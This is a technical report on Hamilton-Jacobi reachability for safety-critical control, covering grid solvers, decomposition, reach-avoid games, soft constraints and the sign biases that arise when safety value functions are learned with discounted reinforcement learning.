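The two-aircraft game is a good test because it has an exact solution for identical aircraft. A. W. Merz found this solution in 1972, with the pursuer at the origin. Mitchell and colleagues reworked it with the evader at the origin, since the two versions aren't symmetric, and used the result to generate the boundary points for the comparison described earlier. The largest error in that comparison was about one grid cell. On finer grids, the average error shrank faster than the cell width, and the largest error shrank almost in proportion to it.

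This test covers a single game with three state variables. Where no exact solution exists, one can compare the results of two programs. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with hj_reachability, a widely used library from Stanford. On the two-aircraft game, the results differed in 4 of the roughly 11,200 cells in the unsafe region. On a pursuit game with four variables, their solver's unsafe region was at first more than 7 per cent smaller than the library's, because the programs used different amounts of smoothing and different rules for extending V past the edge of the grid. With the same settings, the results agreed to within 0.6 per cent. A designer who relies on a coarse grid in four dimensions therefore needs a large buffer, since numerical settings unrelated to the vehicles can change the result this much.

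The air traffic study tested the model as well as the numerical method. Mitchell and colleagues computed unsafe regions in advance for a range of speeds and turn rates, and took flight plans and radar tracks from a national database. They modelled each pair of aircraft as two games, with each aircraft as the pursuer in one and the evader in the other. If either aircraft entered the other's unsafe region, the method reported a conflict. In one case, it reported a conflict between an aircraft approaching San Francisco from Philadelphia and another flying from Anchorage to Los Angeles. The radar data show that the controller ordered the first aircraft down to 24,000 feet.

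Mitchell's 2004 slides, *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*, list 1,590 pairs, 25 detected conflicts and two false alerts (the paper reports three) for an hour of traffic. They also describe the procedure, which was to check whether an aircraft in a reported conflict had deviated from its flight plan. The study therefore measured how well the method agreed with human controllers. It couldn't show what would have happened if the controllers had done nothing.

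### The cost of another variable

A grid with N points along each of n axes has Nⁿ points. With 100 points per axis, three variables need a million values and six need a trillion, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. This method is impractical for the simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, since even two points per axis would need 69 billion values.

In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three variables interactively. Problems with four or five were slow but feasible on a computer with enough memory. In *OptimizedDP* (2022), Bui, Giovanis and colleagues reached six by rewriting the software to use less memory. Their program calculates each new value directly, whereas the older MATLAB toolbox stores the slopes, the dynamics and other intermediate results for the entire grid. They consider six variables the practical limit for a personal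 computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

Weekly and Bayen moved the calculation to a graphics processor, which can solve the two-aircraft game 112 times a second. This is fast enough to recompute the unsafe region while a robot is moving.

| Problem | Points per axis | Total points | Time | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two aircraft, 3 variables (Bui and colleagues) | 100 | 1 million | 0.56 seconds | desktop processor |
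| Two aircraft, 3 variables (Weekly and Bayen) | 51 | 130,000 | 0.009 seconds | graphics processor |
| Two aircraft, 3 variables (Weekly and Bayen) | 101 | 1 million | 0.10 seconds | graphics processor |
| Pursuit, 4 variables (Weekly and Bayen) | 31 | 0.9 million | 0.016 seconds | graphics processor |
| Pursuit, 4 variables (Weekly and Bayen) | 51 | 6.8 million | 0.22 seconds | graphics processor |
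| Underwater vehicle, 6 variables (Bui and colleagues) | 25 | 244 million | about a day | desktop processor |

The times are only a rough guide because the problems and numerical schemes differ. But the speed-up has hardly raised the number of variables that grid solvers can handle. Weekly and Bayen's solver handles at most four, and they write of the exponential growth that "we only move the constants". Derajić puts the general limit for grids at five or six.

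A fast solver is still useful for small problems. A change in the wind or the obstacles can invalidate an unsafe region computed in advance. Recomputing the region many times a second allows the assumed disturbance to be updated to match current conditions.

### Splitting the problem

Some systems with more variables can be split into smaller ones. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, give the example of a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its state consists of two position coordinates, x and y, and a heading. Changes in x and y depend on the heading but not on the other coordinate, so one can solve separate problems for x and heading and for y and heading.

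Suppose the obstacle is a square. The car is inside it only if x and y are both within the square's range, so the controller can avoid it at a given moment by keeping either one out of range. The states from which it can't avoid the square at that moment are therefore exactly those from which it fails in both smaller problems, one for x and one for y. With 251 points per axis, the full calculation took about 80 minutes, and the two smaller ones took about 30 seconds.

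The method has three main restrictions.

- If failure means that either coordinate is in a bad range, the controller must protect both with the same steering wheel. Solving the problems separately can give two incompatible answers, as with the hazards on the two branches of a forked road.
- If one disturbance affects both problems, it may be able to force x into range and able to force y into range, but not both at once. The combined result can then mark safe states as unsafe, though not the reverse.
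- The argument applies to one moment at a time, because x and y must be in range together. To cover a whole horizon, one has to combine the results for each moment and then collect all the unsafe states. Chen and colleagues prove that this is exact if the set of unavoidable states is never empty during the horizon. Otherwise it may miss some unsafe states.

In this way, Chen and colleagues computed the states from which a six-variable quadrotor model can't avoid a box by solving two four-variable problems. For a ten-variable model, where the task was instead to reach a box, they solved problems with four, four and two variables.

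Other methods don't use a grid. For linear systems, Bansal and colleagues describe a generalised *Hopf formula*, which turns computing the value at one state and time into an optimisation problem. The amount of computation then depends on the number of states evaluated, not on the size of a grid. Newer versions extend this to nonlinear systems by approximating the dynamics with linear ones and treating the approximation error as an extra disturbance. According to Weekly and Bayen, the resulting guarantee still errs on the side of caution, but the method doesn't produce the complete map of the boundary that a grid provides.

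## How is a goal added to the requirement of avoiding failure?

A controller that only has to avoid failure can succeed by leaving a car parked forever. To require progress as well, engineers use a *reach-avoid game*, in which the controller must bring the system into a target set without entering the failure set first, and the disturbance acts to prevent this. The sign of a *target function* r identifies the target set, as the sign of the margin function identifies the failure set. The target function is positive inside the target and negative outside.

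If we compute one value for reaching the target and another for avoiding failure, both can be positive even when no policy can reach the target while avoiding failure, because each value can come from a different policy. Suppose a car is parked 30 metres in front of a wall, and its destination is 20 metres behind the wall. The first value is positive because the car can reach the destination if we ignore the wall, and the second is positive because the car can avoid the wall by staying where it is. No policy does both.

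### One score for both requirements

Fisac and colleagues combine the two requirements in a single score for each trajectory. Their function l is at most 0 in the target, and g is above 0 where the state breaks a constraint. The outcome is

min over τ of max{ l(τ), max over s ≤ τ of g(s) }

A negative outcome is a win for the attacker, which is the controller here, so converting the signs gives r = −l and ℓ = −g. (Their l is not the margin ℓ.) Reversing the sign of the outcome gives

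J = max over τ of min{ r(x_τ), min over s ≤ τ of ℓ(x_s) }

For each possible arrival time τ, the expression in braces compares how deep the state is inside the target at τ with the smallest margin up to τ. Both must be positive for the arrival to count. The maximum over τ is taken at the best arrival time.

Here is a short run in the original signs:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
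| l | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| g | −2 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Largest g so far | −2 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Larger of l and the row above | 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

The smallest number in the last row is −1, so the attacker wins and J = 1. The system enters the target at step 2 without breaking the constraint first. It breaks the constraint at step 3, after the game has ended.

Fisac and colleagues also give the outcome for a game in which the constraint must hold until the end:

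max{ min over τ of l(τ), max over s of g(s) }

For the same run, this is max{−1, 4} = 4, which is a loss. With the signs converted, the two scores are 1 and −4. The first version suits a drone that lands and switches off its motors, while the second suits a car that passes a checkpoint and drives on.

### Arriving in a doomed state

The first version can reward a controller for entering a target from which failure is unavoidable. This happens in the row of five cells from the previous section, without the disturbance, if cell 3 is the target and r = 0.5 − |x − 3|. Cell 4 is the failure set, and the current in cell 3 is too strong for the controller to overcome.

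| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target function r | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value for avoiding failure | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value for reaching, then free to fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value for reaching and never failing | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

From cell 2, the controller can let the current carry the system into cell 3 or hold it in cell 2 forever. If the system enters cell 3, it reaches cell 4 one step later, and if it stays in cell 2, it never reaches the target.

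The stricter task is called *reach always-avoid*. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) proves that it can be solved in two standard steps. The first step computes the safety value V for the remaining time. The second solves a reach-avoid game with min{r, V} in place of r, so that a state counts as a target only if the controller can still avoid failure from there. In the row of cells, this minimum is negative everywhere, so no cell counts as a target. The result is exact for two players in continuous time with a finite horizon.

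### Removing a jump in the value

Constraints used to cause trouble for the equations. For example, suppose a raft drifts to the right at 1 metre per second and can't steer. The target is everything beyond x = 10, and a pier between x = 5 and x = 6 blocks all positions with y ≤ 0. If the raft starts at x = 0 and 1 centimetre above the end of the pier, it passes the pier and reaches the target, but if it starts 2 centimetres lower, it hits the pier.

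If we score each raft by how far into the target it gets within 15 seconds without breaking the constraint, the first scores 5 and the second −5. The value therefore jumps between two starting points 2 centimetres apart, and grid methods handle jumps badly.

The published version of *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (2011) removes the jump. It lets every run continue even after violating the constraint, and scores the run by the smaller of its target score and its smallest margin. The rafts then score 0.01 and −0.01, and the value passes continuously through zero. But the size of the value no longer measures how far into the target the system gets.

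Margellos and Lygeros first treated a game in which the system must be in the target at the final time T. With positive meaning success, its equation is the variational inequality for pure safety with a different final condition:

V(x, T) = min{ r(x), ℓ(x) }

To let the system reach the goal at any time, the new game gives the freezing input to the controller instead of the disturbance, which has it in the safety game. A system that has reached the goal then does not have to leave. This change replaces H with max{0, H}, because the controller freezes the system whenever moving would lower the value.

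One test of the method used a model of an underwater vehicle that has no side thruster and must pass four obstacles in a current. The computed set of winning states was smaller when the current could change direction instantly than when it could only turn at a limited rate. Modelling the limited rate required a fourth state variable. A designer can thus make a worst-case analysis less pessimistic, but the computation then needs a larger grid.

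### Targets and obstacles that move

Freezing a vehicle doesn't freeze a moving target, so the target may drift away from a vehicle that has already reached it. An earlier remedy was to treat time as another state variable, which adds a whole dimension to the grid. Fisac and colleagues avoid this with a *double-obstacle* variational inequality. In this report's signs, it is

min{ ℓ(x, t) − V, max{ r(x, t) − V, ∂V/∂t + H } } = 0, with V(x, T) = min{ r(x, T), ℓ(x, T) }

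An "obstacle" here is a function that bounds V, not an object in the vehicle's way. The margin is an upper bound on V, as in the safety game. The target function is a lower bound wherever r ≤ ℓ, because the controller can score r by counting the present moment as its arrival at the target. Between these bounds, ∂V/∂t + H = 0, as before.

On a grid, each time step has three parts:

1. Update V with the Hamiltonian, as in a game without constraints.
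2. Replace V with max{V, r}.
3. Replace V with min{V, ℓ}.

The comparison with the margin comes last, so a state in both the target and the failure set counts as a failure. These comparisons add almost no computing time, so a problem with moving sets takes about as long to solve as one with fixed sets.

Fisac and colleagues checked the method on a problem they could also solve with geometry. A vehicle with a speed of 0.5 must reach a square target that moves down at speed 1.5, while avoiding a square obstacle, 0.2 wide, that moves down at speed 1. The vehicle can't avoid a collision if it starts in a triangle directly below the obstacle. The triangle is about 0.17 deep at its centre, where the best escape route runs sideways and slightly downwards. On grids with 51 to 301 points per axis, the average error in the boundary of the winning region was about a tenth of a grid cell, and the largest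 was about half a cell.

### Whose failure does each function describe?

In a game between an attacker and a defender, one player's failure is the other's success. In the drone game of Bui and colleagues, with positive again meaning good for the attacker, the two functions describe the following events:

| Event | Function | Attacker | Defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker is in the target, or the defender is in an obstacle | r ≥ 0 | succeeds | fails |
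| The defender catches the attacker outside the target, or the attacker is in an obstacle | ℓ < 0 | fails | succeeds |

The target function thus describes the defender's failure as well as the attacker's goal. An attacker can win without reaching the target area if it can make the defender crash.

A negative value means that the defender can stop the attacker from winning, but the defender may not be able to catch the attacker. Bui and colleagues define the defender's winning region as the states from which it can force a capture or a crash, and equate this region with the states whose value favours the defender. The two regions differ if the defender can block the only entrance to the target but can't catch an attacker that runs away. The attacker then never reaches the target, so the value favours the defender, even though the defender can't force a capture or a crash.

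The sign convention changes within the same paper. Bui and colleagues also solve a game about height alone, in which the target is capture and the defender tries to reach it. Low values favour the defender in that game but the attacker in the main game.

### Splitting a drone chase in two

Bui and colleagues reduce the 24 state variables of two quadrotors to nine by keeping only the defender's position and velocity and the attacker's position, each in three dimensions. The simplified attacker can change its velocity instantly, which a real drone can't, so any error from this simplification favours the attacker. Nine variables are still too many for a grid, so the method splits the game into a horizontal game with six variables and a vertical game with three.

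The split needs two further simplifications. The target and the obstacles must extend through all heights, so that they don't affect the vertical game. Capture must be defined as a horizontal distance of at most d_h and a height difference of at most d_z, which makes the capture zone a cylinder instead of a sphere.

Even then, winning both games doesn't guarantee a capture, because both conditions must hold at the same moment. A defender might match the attacker's height after three seconds, overshoot because of its momentum, and be at the wrong height when it gets close horizontally two seconds later.

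Bui and colleagues therefore give the defender a stricter target in each game. In the vertical game, they compute the largest height difference that the attacker can force at any later time. If this is at most d_z, the defender can stay within d_z of the attacker's height indefinitely. The set of such states is a safe set for the margin d_z minus the height difference, and it becomes the new target. The horizontal game gets a similar target, which also requires the defender to keep clear of obstacles. The defender can then maintain one condition while it works to meet the other. The paper proves that this guarantees a capture under certain conditions, and defenders using the method caught quadrotors in a physics simulator.

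### Several targets

A delivery robot may have to visit several places in order. Hirsch and colleagues solve such tasks by generalising the two-step method for reach always-avoid and working backwards from the last target. If the robot must visit target 1 and then target 2, they first compute the value V₂ for reaching target 2. They then solve a reach-avoid game for target 1 with min{r₁, V₂} as the target function, so that arrival at target 1 counts only if the robot can still complete the rest of the task.

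If the order is free, the robot can visit either place first, and the target function becomes

max{ min(r₁, V₂), min(r₂, V₁) }

where V₁ is the value for reaching target 1 alone. With more targets, the method needs one such calculation for every non-empty subset of them. Three targets require 7 reach-avoid games and ten require 1,023, whereas a fixed order requires only one game per target. Earlier work on two-player games with a free order covered two targets and no constraint.

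The method adapts a one-player result that William Sharpless and others published in 2026. That result builds on work about reinforcement learning with two objectives, which Sharpless, Hirsch and others presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR the same year. When there is a disturbance, the decomposition also requires that starting the second part of the task later never makes the whole task easier. Visiting several targets before a deadline meets this condition, because a later start leaves less time. If the constraints change along the way, they can become looser after a target is reached, but not stricter.

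In one counterexample, a point starts at x = 0 and only the disturbance moves it, at a speed of up to 1 in either direction. The point must pass checkpoint 1, then checkpoint 2, without meeting a hazard in between.

| Object | Where | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint 1, first opening | x < 1.5 | between seconds 1 and 2 |
| Hazard | x ≤ 1.5 | from second 2 to second 3 |
| Checkpoint 1, second opening | x < 2.75 | between seconds 3 and 4 |
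| Checkpoint 2 | everywhere | between seconds 4 and 5 |

The point always completes the task. It can't get beyond x = 1 in the first second, so it passes the first opening. If it then misses the hazard, that pass completes the task. If it meets the hazard, it is at x = 1.5 or below at some time up to second 3, so it is below 2.75 just after second 3. It then passes the second opening, which completes the task because the hazard is over.

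The decomposition gives a negative value because it requires the rest of the task to be secure when the point passes checkpoint 1. At the first opening, the disturbance can still push the point down into the hazard. If it pushes the point up at full speed instead, the point is at x = 3 after three seconds and misses the second opening. Along this path, no pass counts as secure, even though the first one turns out to be good enough. The disturbance can't do both in the same run, but the decomposition treats each as still possible.

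The same problem affects *stabilise-avoid* tasks, in which the system must enter the target and then stay there. These tasks don't meet the condition, because staying in the target until the deadline is easier from a later moment than from an earlier one. One can still compute the states from which the controller can hold the system in the target, and use them as a new target. A positive result then guarantees success, because half of the proof by Hirsch and colleagues doesn't use the condition, but the method may also give a negative result when success is possible.

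### When either of two outcomes will do

When two tasks are joined by "and", there may be no policy that completes both, even if each has a favourable value on its own. A task formed by joining two with "or" can also succeed every time although both separate values are unfavourable. Hirsch and colleagues give an example of the "or" case in their paper on unifying the reachability tasks. The dynamics are ẋ = u + w, where u lies between 0 and 1 and w between −1 and 1. The state starts at −2 and the game lasts four seconds. The controller wins if x enters the interval from −1 to 1 at any time, or if x is below 1 at the end.

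The disturbance can prevent either one of the results. Playing w = −1 throughout keeps x at −2 or below, outside the interval, and playing w = 1 throughout brings x to at least 2 by the end. But the disturbance can't prevent both results, because a state that starts at −2 and ends at 1 or above must cross the interval. The value of each separate task is therefore negative, while the value of the combined task is positive.

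To handle such tasks, Hirsch and colleagues define a *generalised reach-avoid* task. The system must either reach a target by time T or be in a separate final set at time T, and in both cases it must avoid failure until then. If k is a function that is positive in the final set, the double-obstacle inequality still applies, and only the final condition changes:

V(x, T) = min{ ℓ(x, T), max{ r(x, T), k(x) } }

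The standard tasks are special cases:

| Task | Target function r | Margin ℓ | Final function k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid failure | −∞ | as given | at least ℓ at time T |
| Reach a target | as given | +∞ | at most r at time T |
| Reach a target, avoiding failure until then | as given | as given | at most r at time T |
| Be in a set at time T | −∞ | +∞ | as given |
| Be in a set at time T, avoiding failure until then | −∞ | as given | as given |

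Setting r to −∞ removes the target, so the first row gives the safety value function. One solver can therefore handle all five tasks.

The final function k can also be the value function of a later task. In one example, two robots share a warehouse floor. Either robot A must reach a shelf within 60 seconds or the slower robot B must reach it within 40, and neither may hit the other or a wall. The method first computes a value function for the states from which A can arrive between seconds 40 and 60, then uses it as k in a 40-second game in which either robot may arrive. In the simulated run, B is too far away to arrive in time and is blocking A's path. It moves aside, and A reaches the shelf.

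The theory covers only finite horizons, and it doesn't reduce the number of state variables. The warehouse problem already needs four variables, although each robot is modeled only as a point on the floor.

### A budget for minor violations

Breaking some limits is less serious than a collision. For example, a battery can run hotter than its recommended temperature for a short time, though this shortens its life. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* distinguishes hard constraints, which must always hold, from soft ones, which the system may violate for a total of at most Q seconds before it reaches the target. The soft constraints must hold at the moment of arrival.

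The method adds a state variable z that works like a countdown. It starts at Q and falls by one per second while the system violates the soft constraint. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the hard and soft margins, the score with positive meaning success is

max over τ of min{ r(x_τ), min over s ≤ τ of ℓ₁(x_s), ℓ₂(x_τ), z(τ) }

The minimum over the whole run is taken only for the hard margin. A single computation covers every budget Q, because Q is just the starting value of z. The computation also gives the smallest budget that suffices from each state, so an operator can compare starting points by how long the system would have to exceed the soft limit. The drawbacks are that the grid needs one more dimension and the score compares seconds with metres.

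The countdown starts and stops abruptly at the edge of the soft constraint, which can make the value jump. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, who developed the method, therefore make the countdown rate increase gradually with the size of the violation. A state that violates the soft constraint by a distance c uses up the budget at the rate c/ε, up to a maximum of 1. This doesn't change the result when the budget is zero, since any lasting violation still uses some budget. With a positive budget, the computed value can be too high because violations smaller than ε use up the budget at less than the full rate.

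To correct for this, the paper requires the value to exceed a bound on the error, and says that the task can be completed from every state that passes this test. The bound is the time the system spends on the ramp when the controller minimises that time and the disturbance maximises it. This bound can be too small, because the controller may have to keep the system on the ramp for longer to reach the target.

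Suppose a vehicle with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second must cross a strip 1 metre wide that violates the soft constraint to reach a target on the other side. The budget is one second, and ε is 1 metre. Crossing takes at least two seconds, so the task is impossible. But the vehicle is never more than half a metre from the edge of the strip, so the ramp counts only half a second of violation. The vehicle could also avoid the ramp by staying where it is, so the paper's error bound is zero and the starting state passes the test. A ramp that begins at a distance ε inside the permitted region and reaches its full rate at the edge would overcount violations instead, and so err on the side of caution.

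## Can the value function be learned, and does its sign survive?

Grids become impractical beyond about six state variables, so for larger systems researchers train a neural network to approximate V. Most use *reinforcement learning*, which works by trial and error. A robot or simulator in state x takes an action u, and the program records the margin ℓ(x) and the next state. It then moves the network's output at x towards a target computed from the margin and the network's output at the next state. Nobody has to write down the dynamics, and the state can be large. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists results for states of up to 112 numbers, based on lidar readings.

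Much of this work leaves out the disturbance. The natural training target is then min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}, the right-hand side of the equation that grid methods solve, but a network trained on it can converge to an incorrect value function.

### Why the plain equation is hard to learn from

Suppose a car is parked 5 metres from a wall with its engine off. The next state is the same as the current one, so the equation for this state is V = min{5, V}. Every number up to 5 satisfies it. The correct value is 5, but a network whose estimate starts at −2 stays at −2. A grid solver avoids this by starting from V = ℓ and decreasing to the largest solution. A network's initial estimates are arbitrary, and a training error can push them below the correct solution at any time.

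An update is a *contraction* if applying it to any two functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most a fixed factor below 1. A contraction has exactly one *fixed point* (a function that the update leaves unchanged), and repeated updates converge to it from any starting function. The plain safety update isn't a contraction. In the row of five cells, it leaves the constant functions −10 and −11 unchanged, so they stay 1 apart.

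Castellano and colleagues worked out what the false solutions look like when the margin has only two values and there is no disturbance. One marks every state as unsafe. Each of the others marks as safe a set that the controller can stay in forever but can't enter from outside. In the row of cells without the disturbance, the true safe set is cells 0, 1 and 2, but marking only cells 0 and 1 as safe also satisfies the equation. The current prevents the controller from moving left out of cell 2, so from there it can reach only cells 2, 3 and 4. Marking all three as unsafe is therefore consistent with the equation.

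These false solutions are too cautious. To keep the network from marking everything as unsafe, Castellano and colleagues add training examples known to be safe. In the row of cells, such examples would rule out the second false solution only if they included cell 2.

### A discount that leaves one solution

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, changed the equation to

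V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If two candidate functions differ by at most e, their maxima over u differ by at most e, and so do the minima with ℓ. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γe, so the update is a contraction.

For the parked car with γ = 0.9, a network that starts with an output of −2 now gives −1.3, −0.67, −0.10 and 0.41 over the next four updates. The sign is correct after the fourth, and the value keeps rising towards 5.

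One can read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. With probability 1 − γ the run ends, and only the present margin counts. According to Ganai and colleagues, the 2019 paper used the equation to train controllers for a simulated lunar lander and a running robot with 18 state variables, three times as many as a grid can handle.

### When a doomed state looks safe

The discounted equation has a single solution, but it isn't V. Suppose failure is unavoidable in n steps, the margin is 1 until then, and it is −1 from the failure onwards. The true value is −1 for every n. Let Vₙ be the discounted value n steps before the failure. Then V₀ = −1, and

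Vₙ = (1 − γ) + γVₙ₋₁

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − Vₙ = γ(1 − Vₙ₋₁), so the distance from 1 shrinks by the factor γ with each step away from the failure. It starts at 2, so

Vₙ = 1 − 2γⁿ

Vₙ is positive once γⁿ falls below one half. At γ = 0.9, V₆ is −0.06 and V₇ is 0.04, so a state that is certain to fail in seven steps looks safe.

The result also depends on how negative the margin is at failure. If it is −10 instead of −1, the same steps give Vₙ = 1 − 11γⁿ. Without discounting, this change would not affect the sign of any value.

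| γ | Doomed states look safe from, with ℓ = −1 at failure | With ℓ = −10 at failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 23 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 239 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 2,397 steps |

For a controller that acts 50 times a second, 69 steps is 1.4 seconds.

The braking car shows the same error with a margin in metres. On the wet road, 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, its true value is −3.3. With ten steps a second, its discounted value is about 17 at γ = 0.9, 0.25 at γ = 0.99 and −2.9 at γ = 0.999. Because the margin falls at every step until the car stops, the discounted value is a weighted average of the margins along the way, with most of the weight on the early ones. The large margins at the start offset the crash, which is the reason for not using sums.

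Discounting can only raise the value. The plain equation takes the smaller of ℓ and the best next value, while the discounted one averages that smaller number with ℓ, so its result can't be lower. A negative discounted value therefore proves that failure is unavoidable from that state, but a state with a positive value may still be unsafe.

Programmers raise γ towards 1 during training, which reduces the bias but slows learning. Guaranteeing that an error halves takes 7 updates at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. These numbers match the table's middle column because both come from the condition that γⁿ falls below one half. A γ close to 1 also makes the result more sensitive to imperfect training. If the two sides of the equation differ by up to ε, the network can be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a mismatch of 0.01 allows an error of 1, enough to flip the sign of any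 value smaller than 1 in magnitude.

### Discounting the margin itself

The 2018 paper *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* instead multiplies the margin at step t by γᵗ and takes the minimum of the results. The equation is

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), γ max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

which is also a contraction. In the example with failure in n steps, the value is now −γⁿ, which is negative however far away the failure is.

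The drawback is that γᵗℓ(xₜ) shrinks to zero over an infinite horizon for any bounded margin, so its minimum can't be positive, even at a safe state. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that every safe state then has a value of exactly 0, so a positive lower bound on V can't be used to certify safety. Doomed states far from failure also have values close to zero. At γ = 0.9, a state 44 steps from failure has a value of −0.0097, and a network with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish it from a safe state.

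Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, object that this discount can make the computed safe set too large or too small because it gives late failures less weight. The plain formula gives the correct sign in the example, but shifting the margin can make it wrong. If the designer subtracts 1 from every margin before discounting, safe states score 0 and the failure scores −2. The discounted minimum is then −2γⁿ, and adding the 1 back gives 1 − 2γⁿ, the same biased value as before.

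### Learning to reach a target

In reach-avoid problems the discount errs on the side of caution. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use an equation that reads, with positive meaning success,

V = (1 − γ) min{r, ℓ} + γ min{ ℓ, max{ r, max over u of V(next) } }

where r is the target function. The first term again covers the case in which the run ends now. When the task is only to avoid failure, a run that ends early has succeeded. When the task is to reach a target, a run that ends early has usually not arrived, so it counts against the controller.

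Suppose the controller can reach the target in n steps, r is −1 before arrival and 1 on arrival, and ℓ stays at 1. The discounted value is then 2γⁿ − 1, the mirror image of the earlier result. At γ = 0.9, this is negative for targets seven or more steps away, so they wrongly appear unreachable. Hsu and colleagues proved that the set of states with a favourable value never includes a losing state. They also proved that as γ rises, the set grows and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set.

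The proof covers the exact solution of the equation, which a trained network only approximates. A network can therefore predict success from a state where its own policy fails, an error the theorem rules out for the exact solution. For a simulated car that had to reach a disc without leaving a larger one, the rate of these errors, called the *false-success rate*, was 6.6 per cent with a tight turning circle and 7.9 per cent with a wide one. For the lunar lander, which has six state variables, the rate was 20 per cent.

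The alternative is to add up rewards for reaching the target and penalties for crashing. Hsu and colleagues compared this sum with the reach-avoid equation on a point moving among obstacles. Policies trained on the sum did reasonably well when the penalty was large enough, but the point often passed close to the obstacles. When two thin obstacles were placed in front of the target, these policies failed to steer around them from the central region, even when a collision ended the training run. The reach-avoid equation gave correct outcomes nearly everywhere.

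If the dynamics are random, a learner that averages over next states no longer computes a worst case. Ganai and colleagues describe a version that replaces the margin with 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, so the result is the lowest achievable probability of failure:

φ(x) = 1 in the failure set, and otherwise the minimum over u of the average of φ(next)

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discounted equation whose value is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely. The sign of this value doesn't separate safe states from unsafe ones, so the user must decide what probability is acceptable.

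### Training against an opponent

To account for a disturbance w, the learner takes the minimum over w before taking the maximum over u. Hsu and colleagues trained a network for a game between two cars, in which the attacker must reach a disc without leaving the arena or being caught by the defender. The network outputs a table with one entry for each pair of steering actions. The attacker picks the row whose lowest entry is highest, and the defender then picks the lowest entry in that row.

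An imperfect controller makes the estimated value too low, but an imperfect disturbance makes it too high, because the controller appears safe in states where a better opponent would make it fail. In the first of two tests of the size of this problem, Hsu and colleagues let the trained players compete from about 11.4 million starting states and found a false-success rate of 23.3 per cent. This rate measures only whether the network's values match the outcomes of its own policies.

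The second test replaced the trained defender with a search. The search divided 50 time steps into ten intervals, allowed three steering actions in each, and tried all 59,049 sequences. Among 500 starting states from which the trained attacker had beaten the trained defender, the search found a way to stop the attacker in 33 per cent. Among 500 from which the attacker had lost, the outcome changed in only 1.2 per cent. In one case, the trained defender chased the attacker when, according to the search, it should have blocked the way to the target. In others, an odd turn by the defender led to states that were rare in the network's training.

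*Safety-Guaranteed Autonomy under Uncertainty* (Lee, 2022) also extracts both players' policies from a learned value function, for a six-variable game with three carts. Before that, it compares a two-variable version with the result of a table-based method.

### Fitting the differential equation

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, uses no discount. It trains a network V(x, t) on the finite-horizon variational inequality, where the final condition V(x, T) = ℓ(x) selects the solution. The program draws random states and times, inserts the network and its slopes into the equation, and reduces

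|V(x, T) − ℓ(x)| + c · |min{ ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + H }|

where c sets the relative weight of the two errors. The second error is the *residual*, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation. No grid is necessary, but the program needs a formula for the dynamics to calculate H, and Hsu and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually also require the control to enter the dynamics linearly.

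A small average residual doesn't guarantee a small error in V. The false solution from the section on computation, W = min{1, 1 + |x| − τ}, satisfies the final condition exactly and has zero residual everywhere except at its kinks. A network built from smooth functions would have to round off the valley at x = 0, which produces a residual there. But if the rounded part is 0.01 wide and the samples cover an interval of length 10, only one sample in a thousand falls in it. The sign at x = 0 can therefore be wrong while the training error is close to zero.

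### A cost that is zero wherever the state is safe

In January 2026, Solanki and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning can converge to the solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation while keeping both the discount and the correct sign, which neither approach above settles. Their proof covers finite horizons and a single player, and it relies on changing what the value measures. The running cost h is zero outside the set of interest and negative inside it, and the value V is the total of h over the run. If that set is the failure set and the controller maximises the total, V is negative where failure is unavoidable and zero elsewhere.

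A total is harmless here because no moment has a positive score that could offset a failure. Discounting is harmless too, since it multiplies each cost by a positive weight and so can't change its sign. The proof then has three parts:

1. The value is the only bounded viscosity solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation with V = 0 at the final time.
2. With a discount rate λ > 0, an update over a time step σ is a contraction with factor e^(−λσ).
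3. The discrete updates that a program can carry out converge to the viscosity solution as the time step shrinks. This uses a general theorem by Guy Barles and Panagiotis Souganidis on numerical schemes.

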